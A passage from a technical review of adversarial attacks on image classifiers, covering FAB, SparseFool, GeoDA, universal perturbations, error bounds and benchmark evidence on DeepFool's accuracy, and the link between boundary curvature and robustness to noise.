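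Averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five ℓ2 perturbation sizes per model, robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB and 44.9% under PGD, with 100 restarts for each attack. Part of this gap comes from one MNIST model with masked gradients. Under ℓ∞ the two attacks were almost equal, and on a reduced version of ImageNet PGD was slightly stronger in both norms. FAB's clearest advantage is that, as with DeepFool, the scale of the logits does not affect it. On a published CIFAR-10 defense with very large logits, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB. Dividing the logits by a million and choosing a better step size lowered the robust accuracy under PGD to 2.5%.

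FAB computes a new linearization at every iteration, so each one needs to be accurate only near the current point, not all the way from the original image.

### SparseFool: changing few pixels

Finding the smallest number of pixels that changes a label is NP-hard, so attacks usually minimize the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, instead. Without pixel limits, the ℓ1 step changes only one pixel, which often ends up far outside the valid range. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, found that an ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled a standard ImageNet network on almost every image while changing 0.037% of the pixels. Clipping the resulting images to valid values reduced the fooling rate to 13%. Clipping during the attack's iterations did not help.

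SparseFool uses ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool to locate the boundary, then solves the sparse problem against a hyperplane there:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point xᵢ until the label changes from c to some class k. Call the result x_B.
2. Compute the normal w = ∇fₖ(x_B) − ∇f_c(x_B).
3. Starting from xᵢ, find the smallest valid ℓ1 change that reaches the hyperplane w·(x − x_B) = 0.
4. If the label is still c, repeat from the new point.

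For line 3, SparseFool picks the pixel d with the largest |w_d| and changes it by

r_d = |w·(x − x_B)| / |w_d| · sign(w_d)

If this takes the pixel out of range, SparseFool clips it, sets it aside and moves on to the pixel with the next largest entry. With the gap of 5, w = (3, −4) and pixels (0.5, 0.9), the second pixel would have to fall by 1.25 but can fall by only 0.9. That leaves a gap of 1.4, which the first pixel closes by rising 0.467. This order is optimal for a flat boundary, because changing the pixel with the largest entry reduces the gap most per unit of change.

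Modas and colleagues expected a single round to be enough, as it should be if the boundary is flat, but in many cases it was not. A sparse perturbation has a much greater Euclidean length than the minimal ℓ2 one, so it can move the image far from x_B, to where the boundary has curved away from the hyperplane. The outer loop addresses this problem, as does a parameter λ ≥ 1, which places the hyperplane at xᵢ + λ(x_B − xᵢ), at or beyond the estimated boundary. A larger λ needs fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

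SparseFool changed the labels of all 4,000 ImageNet test images on each of four networks. The median share of changed pixels was between 0.14% and 0.29%, and each image took 5 to 10 seconds on one graphics card. Setting a similar number of random pixels to their extreme values fooled the same networks on only 10% to 18% of images.

Sparser perturbations than these exist. On a CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels, or about 11 out of 1,024. An evolutionary search that uses no gradients needed only one or two pixels, but it took about 300 times as long, and Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. Croce and Hein also found SparseFool weak as an ℓ1 attack. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models had an average robust accuracy of 64.5% against SparseFool, compared with 29.5% against FAB. They used their own reimplementation of SparseFool and scored the total change,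 which is a proxy for the number of changed pixels that SparseFool is meant to minimize. Even so, a gap this large suggests that one hyperplane per round approximates the decision boundary poorly over such long distances.

### GeoDA: finding the hyperplane without gradients

An attacker who can only submit images and see the predicted label has no gradient to work with. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, estimate the boundary's normal from labels alone. They start from a boundary point x_B, which a binary search between the original image and any misclassified image can find. They then add N random Gaussian vectors ηᵢ to x_B, one at a time, and query the label of each result. The estimate is the average

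μ = (1/N) Σ ρᵢ ηᵢ, with ŵ = μ/‖μ‖₂

where ρᵢ is +1 if the label differs from the original and −1 if it does not. If the boundary is flat, every term has a positive component along the true normal, so these components add up. The components in other directions are equally likely to be positive or negative, and they tend to cancel.

GeoDA then returns to the original image x, moves along ŵ until the label changes, and uses that boundary point for the next iteration:

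xₜ = x + r̂ₜ ŵₜ, where r̂ₜ is the smallest distance at which the label changes

Each perturbation is therefore perpendicular to the latest estimated hyperplane, as in SuperDeepFool. For the ℓ∞ norm, GeoDA moves along sign(ŵ) instead.

Most of the cost comes from the high dimension of images. With noise of standard deviation σ in d dimensions, the average component along the normal is about 0.8σ, and the part that has not yet cancelled has length of about σ√(d/N). The cosine between ŵ and the true normal is then roughly

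0.8 / √(0.64 + d/N)

An ImageNet image of the usual size has d = 150,528. Even on a flat boundary, 10,000 queries at one point give a cosine of only about 0.2, which makes the perturbation about five times the minimal length. Restricting the noise to low-frequency patterns reduces the effective dimension, and Rahmati and colleagues report that this shortened the perturbations by about 27%.

They also work out how to divide a fixed number of queries among the iterations. Errors in early iterations matter less because later iterations correct them, so the number of queries should grow by a constant factor at each iteration. With the setting they chose, it grows by about 40% each time.

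On ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries per image, GeoDA's median ℓ2 distance was 1.06, compared with 1.85 for HopSkipJump, a leading attack of the same kind. The same table lists 0.026 for DeepFool, which has access to gradients. That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 estimate for GoogLeNet, which corresponds to about 0.4 when pixels run from 0 to 1, so the figures may be on different scales.

GeoDA needs the boundary to be nearly flat over the region that the noise covers. Otherwise, the labels no longer indicate which side of one hyperplane each point is on. If the noise is too large, every noisy image gets a wrong label and the average gives no information about the normal. The same thing happens if the noise is too small, because the binary search leaves x_B slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. Rahmati and colleagues choose the noise level so that about half of the queries keep the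 original label.

The boundary must also not bend too sharply relative to its distance. Their Theorem 1 assumes unlimited queries and κr < 1, where r is the minimal distance and κ is the boundary curvature, the reciprocal of a radius. Under these assumptions, r̂ₜ converges to r, and the excess shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The product κr is essentially the ratio that determined whether SuperDeepFool converged or oscillated on the ellipse.

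The theorem also requires a good starting point, a condition its statement omits. Suppose the image lies between two parallel flat boundaries, 1 unit from one and 2 units from the other. If GeoDA starts on the farther boundary, the normal there points straight from the image to that boundary, so r̂ₜ stays at 2.

### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v that changes the labels of most images when added to them. They require ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, so that v is hard to see, and a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ. The algorithm uses DeepFool as a subroutine on a set X of training images:

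1. Set v = 0.
2. While the fooling rate of v on X is below 1 − δ, go through the images xᵢ in X and carry out lines 3 and 4 for each.
3. If xᵢ + v still has the label of xᵢ, run DeepFool from xᵢ + v to get the additional perturbation Δv that changes it.
4. Replace v by the vector closest to v + Δv that satisfies the size limit.

For the ℓ2 norm, line 4 rescales v + Δv to length ξ if it is longer than ξ. For ℓ∞, it clips each entry to the range [−ξ, ξ]. Each pass over the data needs at most one DeepFool run per image. Afterward, attacking a new image only requires adding v to it.

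The main experiments used 10,000 ImageNet training images and pixel values from 0 to 255. The limit was 10 for ℓ∞ and 2,000 for ℓ2, which is about 4% of the average length of an image. These are the fooling rates on 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used:

| Network | ℓ2, ξ = 2,000 | ℓ∞, ξ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
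| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

On CaffeNet, a random vector of ℓ2 length 2,000 fooled the network on only 10% of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities in how the boundary is oriented near different images. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images.

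A universal perturbation for fooling many images at once, at 4% of the image's length, is about 20 times as long as DeepFool's average perturbation for a single image on GoogLeNet. The algorithm does not minimize the length of the universal perturbation, and processing the images in a different order produces a quite different perturbation v.

DeepFool computes a new linearization for every image, so the algorithm does not rely on a single hyperplane for all of them. But the algorithm is not guaranteed to stop. A step that changes one image's label can restore another's original label, and line 4 can shorten v enough to undo the change the step was meant to make.

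Later methods for this task do not use DeepFool. According to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, one computes the directions that most strongly affect a network's internal features and needs only a few images. Another, called fast-feature-fool, uses no training data.

### Bounding the error near the boundary

None of these attacks shows how far its distance is from the true minimum. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain such a bound by simplifying DeepFool. Their method computes the gradient only at the original image x and follows that direction to the boundary. The distance it reports, t(x), is the smallest t > 0 for which

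f(x − t · sign(f(x)) ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖) = 0

The method finds t by searching along the line, using only forward passes. With several classes, it repeats this for each alternative class and keeps the shortest distance.

Let d(x) be the true ℓ2 distance. Since t(x) belongs to an actual boundary point, d(x) ≤ t(x). The paper's main theorem adds a lower bound for every x that lies within some distance σ of the boundary:

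t(x)/ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ t(x), with ρ = 2 cos α

for a chosen angle α between 0 and 45 degrees.

The proof combines two facts about points close to a smooth boundary. First, the gradient at x is within the angle α of the normal at the nearest boundary point p. Second, near p the boundary stays within βd of its tangent plane, for some β < 1. A line that leaves x along the gradient therefore crosses the boundary within a distance of (1 + β)d/cos α. Setting β = cos 2α keeps the crossing inside the region where the second fact holds. Since 1 + cos 2α = 2 cos² α, the limit becomes 2d cos α.

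A small α requires a very accurate gradient direction, while an α near 45 degrees requires an almost flat boundary. The best balance is at about 43 degrees, where ρ is about 1.461. The theorem then holds at least up to

σ = 0.135 · (smallest gradient norm near the boundary) / (largest Hessian norm near the boundary)

where the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The published proofs of this radius confuse the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, but using ℓ2 throughout gives a radius at least as large. For a linear classifier the Hessian is zero and σ is infinite.

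The guarantee is very conservative on the ellipse. The Hessian norm is 8 and the smallest gradient norm on the boundary is 4, so σ is at most 0.067. At (1, 0.5), well outside this range, t is 0.353 and the true distance is 0.350, so the two differ by far less than the guaranteed factor of 1.461. However, the guarantee can fail outside the range. At (0.1, 0), near the center, the gradient points along the long axis and t is 1.9. Dividing by ρ gives a supposed lower bound of 1.30, although the boundary is less than 1 unit away. The smaller of t/ρ and σ is a safe lower bound at any point.

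The theorem assumes that f is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary stays within a bounded region. The last assumption is mild because images occupy a bounded region. ReLU networks violate the first because they are not differentiable everywhere. Brau and colleagues suggest treating such a network as an approximation of a smooth function, but a smooth function that closely approximates a kink has a huge Hessian near the kink, which makes σ tiny.

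For real networks σ is unknown, so the tests use an empirical estimate. Brau and colleagues computed t for four small networks and compared it with a reference distance, the smallest found by DeepFool and two much slower attacks. Using 60% of the test images, they estimated σ as the smallest reference distance at which t exceeded 1.461 times that distance. The estimate was 0.59 for MNIST and 0.58 for traffic signs, but only 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

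Within these ranges, t/ρ was almost always a valid lower bound on the reference distance. It failed for one of 852 images on CIFAR-10 (0.12%) and, in the worst case, for 0.54% of images on traffic signs. The method needed about 16 evaluations of the network per class, only one of which involved a gradient. CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound from gradients at random nearby points, failed on 32% to 67% of the same images. The comparison is unfair to CLEVER, which had 20 evaluations per class instead of the recommended 512,000.

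These results support the theory near the boundary, but they don't certify any image. The reference distance is an upper bound, so a closer adversarial example that all three attacks missed would hide a failure and could also make the estimate of σ too large. The range is also narrow, and the 852 CIFAR-10 images in it are less than a tenth of the test set. Among correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with reference distances up to 0.5, t averaged 0.483 and the reference distance averaged 0.283, a ratio of 1.71, so t/ρ must be too high for at least some of those images.

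## How accurate DeepFool's distances have proved

In 2015 DeepFool found shorter perturbations than either of the attacks it was compared with. On large networks, later attacks found perturbations much shorter than DeepFool's, in some cases less than a third as long. On small networks, where a verifier can compute the exact distance, DeepFool's error is much smaller.

### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured ρ, the average ratio of perturbation length to image length, on six networks. They ran the penalized optimization of Szegedy and colleagues only on the four smaller ones. Each entry gives ρ, with the time per image in parentheses:

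| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Penalized optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | – |
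| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | – |

All three methods give upper bounds on the minimal distance, so the smallest value is the best estimate. DeepFool's was the smallest on every network, and DeepFool ran more than 30 times faster than the penalized optimization. That was a strong result in 2015, but it doesn't show that the perturbations were close to minimal, because it only compares DeepFool with two other methods.

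Part of the gap between DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method is an artifact of using a single ε for each dataset, chosen to fool the network on 90% of the images. Suppose ten images need an ε of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 units. Fooling nine of them takes ε = 9, which is then applied to every image. The average image needs 5.5, so the method's estimate of the average is 64% too high.

The table's use of ℓ2 also widens the gap, because a sign step is the best linear step for ℓ∞. If both steps reach the same flat boundary, the sign step is longer in ℓ2 by a factor of √n ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, where n is the number of pixel values and w is the gradient. This factor is about 1.25 when the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, and larger when a few pixels dominate. On the Network in Network, the sign method's perturbations were three times the size of DeepFool's in ℓ∞, compared with five times in ℓ2.

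*AttackBench* searched for the smallest successful ε for each image, which removed the sign method's disadvantage of having to use a single ε. Under ℓ∞, the sign method then had a higher optimality score than DeepFool on four of the five CIFAR-10 models. DeepFool led only on the standard network, by 67.0% to 56.2%. Much of DeepFool's apparent advantage in 2015 therefore seems to have come from how the comparison was set up, at least for ℓ∞.

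### Training on DeepFool's perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on perturbed images, for five extra passes through the training data at half the earlier learning rate. Fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbed images raised robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on the Network in Network. Test error fell slightly on all four networks, for example from 22.6% to 20.0% on the CIFAR-10 LeNet.

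Fine-tuning on fast-gradient-sign images raised the test error on all four networks (to 28.6% on the same LeNet) and made some of them less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed this to the length of the perturbations. Their experiment with doubled and tripled DeepFool perturbations supports that explanation, because robustness fell even though the direction stayed the same.

The experiment's weakness is that it used DeepFool both to generate the training images and to measure the distances. Training a network against an attack can make the attack less accurate on that network, in which case the reported distance grows more than the real one.

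A later experiment used other attacks as a check. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool's perturbations and compared it with one trained on perturbations from DDN, a slower minimum-norm attack that takes gradient steps and enlarges or shrinks the permitted perturbation after each one. Under SuperDeepFool, the median distance was 1.01 for the first network and 0.73 for the DDN-trained one. But under FMN the median was 1.43 for both, and under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 size of ε = 0.5 the robust accuracies were 68.1% and 67.5%. The SuperDeepFool-trained network looks more robust, but by how much depends heavily on the attack and on ε.

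### Exact distances on small networks

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the distances found by attacks with the true minimum rather than with each other. They computed exact ℓ∞ distances with MIPVerify, a verifier that turns the search for the closest adversarial example into an optimization problem with integer variables. They tested about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained nine networks, one for each combination of three architectures and three training methods. Two of the methods were forms of adversarial training.

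The table shows how much longer the attacks' distances were, on average, than the exact ones. R² measures how well a straight-line formula predicts the exact distance from the reported one, with 1 being a perfect fit. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, is a refined form of the penalized optimization.

| Attack | Excess, MNIST | R², MNIST | Excess, CIFAR-10 | R², CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
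| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.92 | 6.1% | 0.99 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.98 | 19.4% | 0.95 |
| C&W | 17.5% | 0.91 | 10.7% | 0.93 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 0.76 | 31.8% | 0.85 |
| Best of seven attacks | 4.1% | 0.99 | 2.2% | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool was the most accurate single attack. For 95% of the images, its distance differed from the exact one by at most 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image. It was also more accurate than the sign method, even though that method again had an ε chosen for each image.

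Marro and Lombardi point out that a predictable error does little harm. If an attack's distances are always 10% too long, dividing them by 1.1 corrects them. DeepFool's R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 suggests that such a correction would work well there, although finding the right factor requires computing exact distances first.

These networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, whereas ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The standard CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of test images correctly. The comparison also leaves out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which MIPVerify could not prove that it had found the minimum, and those may well be harder for attacks too.

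### Shorter perturbations on large networks

Nobody can compute exact distances for a network like ResNet-50, so the best available reference is the shortest perturbation any attack has found. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared seven ℓ2 attacks on the same models. One of them, ALMA, minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for keeping the original label, and adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs.

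The table gives the median distance, with the average number of gradient computations per image in parentheses. The last column is the fooling rate on the robust MNIST network.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust MNIST network | Fooling rate, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) | 93.4% |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) | 100% |
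| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) | 100% |
| FAB | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) | 99.98% |
| FMN | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) | 89.1% |
| DDN | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) | 99.3% |
| C&W | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) | – (90,000) | 4.6% |

On the standard ResNet-50, DeepFool's median distance was more than three times that of the best attack. A line search would probably not close much of this gap, since it shortened DeepFool's distances by only 15% to 19% on CIFAR-10. Correcting the direction matters more. SuperDeepFool, which does this, lowered the median from 0.31 to 0.09 using 14 more gradients per image than DeepFool.

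The MNIST result is worse still. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9, so a perturbation of 5.31 is more than half as long as the image. At that size, the attack provides very little information about how the network treats images that look like the original. ALMA's median of 1.26 is the shortest, but SuperDeepFool's median was within 9% of it and required about a twentieth as many gradient computations.

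Attacks with a fixed number of iterations can also fail badly if the user sets that number too low. On the MNIST network, cutting the iterations from 1,000 to 100 reduced FMN's fooling rate from 89% to 68% and made ALMA's median perturbation about four times as large. DeepFool and SuperDeepFool avoid this choice because they stop when the label changes.

On a standard Wide ResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, DeepFool's distance is about three times SuperDeepFool's by one of the two conflicting DeepFool figures (0.26) and about twice by the other (0.19). The gap also appears on a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, where the median distance was 0.29 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool.

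### When the error differs between models

DeepFool overestimates distances by a factor that varies between models, which distorts comparisons of their robustness. On ImageNet, adversarial training increased the median distance by a factor of 4.4 when measured with DeepFool (from 0.31 to 1.36) and 8.9 when measured with SuperDeepFool (from 0.09 to 0.80). Both attacks rank the two networks correctly, but DeepFool underestimates the improvement factor by about half.

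In another experiment, DeepFool erred in the opposite direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, with and without max-pooling. A max-pooling layer divides its input into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each.

| Attack | ResNet-18, no pooling | ResNet-18, max-pooling | MobileNet, no pooling | MobileNet, max-pooling |
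|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ALMA | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Max-pooling more than doubles the distance DeepFool finds on ResNet-18, but increases the distances SuperDeepFool and ALMA find by 31% and 21%. (Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe the effect as up to 50% for DeepFool and 4% for the other two, but these numbers match the differences in distance multiplied by 100, not the relative changes.) Some of the benefit is real, because ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255 was 17.2% with max-pooling and 1.1% without it.

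They do not explain why DeepFool does so badly here. One likely contributor is that the gradient of a maximum depends only on the value that is currently largest. For example, let f = max(a, b) + c, starting from a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 0. DeepFool's first step lowers a and c by 0.5 each and leaves b alone. b is now larger than a, so the second step lowers b and c by 0.2 each, which reaches the boundary at f = 0. The total perturbation has length 0.88, but lowering a and b to 0.63 and c to −0.63 reaches the boundary with a length of 0.78. DeepFool lowered a to 0.5, but b ended at 0.7, so lowering a below 0.7 had no effect on the final value of f. In a network with thousands of max-pooling windows, this can happen in many places.

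### Independent tests

SuperDeepFool's developers ran the comparisons above, so an independent test is especially useful. *AttackBench* covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Foolbox's ℓ2 DeepFool averaged an optimality score of 40.6% across the five CIFAR-10 models, among the five worst results, while DDN averaged 92.9%.

An attack can score fairly high even if its perturbations are much longer than necessary. The score compares the area above the attack's robust-accuracy curve with the area above the best curve, up to the distance at which the best attacks have fooled the model on every image. Suppose that distance is 1.0 and the minimum distances average 0.2. An attack whose distances average 0.4 and never exceed 1.0 then scores (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.2) = 75%, although its perturbations are on average twice as long as necessary. DeepFool's 67.2% on the standard network is therefore consistent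 with the large errors that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found.

DeepFool scored lowest on a model whose defense masks gradients by keeping only the largest activations in each layer. Foolbox's version changed the label of every image but scored 0.9%, so almost all of its perturbations were far too long. A fooling rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that the distances are accurate. FAB, which linearizes the boundary in the same way, scored at most 1.4% in two of its three versions. DDN scored 83.2% on the same model, and the best version of APGD scored 95.8%.

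SuperDeepFool is not among the 20 attacks, so the evidence for its accuracy still comes mainly from its developers, who may not have used the best settings for rival attacks. In their ImageNet comparison, DDN's median distance on the standard ResNet-50 was 70% longer than FMN's, but in *AttackBench*, DDN ranked first among ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, ahead of FMN. SuperDeepFool's lead over DDN might therefore be smaller in an independent test, though the two comparisons used different models. Its lead over DeepFool is too large for the settings to matter much.

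### AutoAttack++

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used SuperDeepFool to speed up AutoAttack. The most expensive of AutoAttack's four attacks is the version of APGD that aims at one wrong class at a time. AutoAttack++ replaces it with at most ten iterations of SuperDeepFool, and if the resulting perturbation is longer than ε, rescales it to fit. They tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ2 size of 0.5:

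| Model | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack++ | Gradients, AutoAttack | Gradients, AutoAttack++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.3% | 82.1% | 1,259 | 600 |
| 2 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1,469 | 668 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 1,240 | 432 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 68.4% | 934 | 715 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 846 | 614 |
| 6 | 67.6% | 63.4% | 721 | 511 |

AutoAttack++ saved more than half of the gradient computations on the first three models and about a quarter on the others. On model 4 it gave a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack, so it missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack had found. A test meant to expose weak defenses shouldn't miss adversarial examples to save computation, even if it misses only a few.

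The much lower figures on models 5 and 6 are harder to interpret. If they are correct, SuperDeepFool fooled these models on about 40 of every 1,000 images that survived all of AutoAttack. Yet Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also report that, in a test on 1,000 images, SuperDeepFool and the attack it replaces fooled a model on the same images with only a handful of exceptions. Rescaling could make the figures too low if the code counts a shortened perturbation as a success without rechecking the label. The paper does not describe such a check, so these two results need confirmation.

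A safer variant runs SuperDeepFool first and then all four of AutoAttack's original attacks on the images where it fails. This variant was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack. With the same random choices, its measured robust accuracy cannot be higher than AutoAttack's, because it skips the original attacks only on images where SuperDeepFool has already succeeded.

### When DeepFool is still good enough

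DeepFool is still useful when a project needs many distances and only their general trend matters. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to track the average distance to the boundary after every pass through the training data. They sampled 1,000 training and test images and attacked them under two norms, which took tens of thousands of attacks over 40 passes. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded.

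On networks with ordinary training, the average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the test error was still improving. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. These are large changes within one network, so a rough attack can plausibly detect them. But DeepFool's error may also change as the network trains. Running a stronger attack on a few hundred images at the start, middle and end of training would show whether it does.

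DeepFool's saving in time can be smaller than its saving in gradient computations. In *AttackBench*, the original DeepFool code used 24 backward passes per image on one adversarially trained network, while Foolbox's DDN used 1,000. The original code still took more than half as long as DDN, probably because it handles images one at a time. Foolbox's DeepFool, which processes images in batches, took less than a tenth of DDN's time.

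Plain DeepFool is hard to justify for publishing distances on a modern network or comparing different architectures. SuperDeepFool needs only about 10 to 15 more gradients per image, and a slower attack such as DDN or ALMA can check a sample of its results. AutoAttack is the better starting point when gradient masking is possible, because one of its attacks doesn't use gradients.

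## Boundary curvature and robustness to random noise

Networks that fail under tiny adversarial perturbations tolerate much larger random ones. In the earlier CaffeNet experiments, a random vector about 15 times as long as DeepFool's average perturbation changed the label of only 10% of images. Geometry explains most of this gap if the decision boundary is nearly flat.

### A random direction and a flat boundary

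Suppose the boundary is a hyperplane at distance r from the image, and let n be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. For a random vector v, also of length 1, the distance to the boundary is again r divided by the cosine between v and n. The absolute value allows the image to move either way along v:

t = r / |v·n|

The squares of the d entries of v add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so (v·n)² averages 1/d. A typical |v·n| is therefore about 1/√d, and t is about √d times r.

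A standard ImageNet input has d = 150,528 dimensions, so √d is about 388. GoogLeNet's average minimal perturbation was about 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm. If the decision boundaries were flat, a perturbation in a typical random direction would have to be about √d times as large, or 74% of the image's norm, to change the prediction.

The distance to the boundary along a random direction v varies widely, because √d (v·n) behaves almost like a standard normal variable. The distance is less than 0.51√d r for about 5% of directions, more than 1.48√d r for half, and more than 16√d r for 5%. Its mean is infinite because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

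Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this result for linear classifiers. They measured robustness to noise as the length at which a fraction ε of random vectors changes the label. For ε below 1/12, this length lies between √d r / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d r / √(1 − 12ε). At ε = 1%, the bounds are 0.31√d r and 1.07√d r, and the normal approximation gives 0.43√d r.

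The experiments also included support vector machines (SVMs) trained to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5. For the linear SVM, the average adversarial distance was 0.08 and the noise length at ε = 1% was 0.97, about 12 times as long. The normal approximation also predicts a ratio of about 12, which is √784 = 28 divided by 2.33, the 99th percentile of the standard normal distribution. SVMs with polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3, which have curved boundaries, had ratios of about 11 and 10.

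### Semi-random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases between random and adversarial noise. They pick a random m-dimensional subspace S of the input space and look for the smallest perturbation in S that changes the label, which they call semi-random noise. This is noise in a single random direction when m = 1 and the ordinary minimal perturbation when m equals the input dimension d.

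For a flat boundary, the best direction inside S is the projection of n onto S. The squared length of this projection averages m/d, so the distance to the boundary inside S is about

√(d/m) · r

If the attacker controls a random 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needed is only ten times the minimal distance, which may still be too small to see. Some practical attacks work this way, including SimBA. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) reports that SimBA changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values of an ImageNet image, about 1.1% of them, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

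Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper turns the estimate into bounds. For a single flat boundary, the distance inside S is between √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ times √(d/m) r with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))))

Both constants approach 1 as m grows. For m = 250 and δ = 0.05, √ζ₁ is 0.90 and √ζ₂ is 1.13. With L classes, the guaranteed probability falls to 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, because a random subspace might line up with any of the boundaries.

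### Curvature as the size of a ball

A curved boundary can be much nearer or farther in a random direction than its tangent plane. Fawzi and colleagues measure this curvature using balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The boundary curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest of these radii over the whole boundary.

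A ball of any size can touch a flat boundary without crossing it, so κ = 0. A sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. The ellipse from the earlier examples curves most sharply at its tip (2, 0), where the largest ball that touches the boundary from inside without crossing it has radius 0.5, so κ = 2.

This κ also depends on how close different parts of the boundary are to one another. At (0, 1), the circle that best fits the ellipse has radius 4, but a ball touching the ellipse there from the inside can have a radius of at most 1, because a larger ball would cross the opposite side. Similarly, two parallel boundaries 3 units apart have κ = 2/3, even though both are flat.

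### The theorem for curved boundaries

Let r be the distance from the image to the boundary with one other class, and r_S the corresponding distance inside S. Theorem 2 combines the curvature, the distance and the dimensions into one number:

A = κ r ζ₂ d/m

If A is at most 0.2, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

(1 − 0.625A) √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ r_S/r ≤ (1 + 2.25A) √ζ₂ √(d/m)

With κ = 0, these are the bounds for a flat boundary. Corollary 1 extends the result to L classes by inserting the largest allowed value, A = 0.2:

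0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ r_S/r ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m)

Here r and r_S are the distances to the nearest boundary with any class, and the probability is at least 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. The curvature condition has to hold only for classes whose boundaries are no farther away than the upper bound on r_S. Each condition concerns the boundary between two classes, so corners where several classes meet do not violate it.

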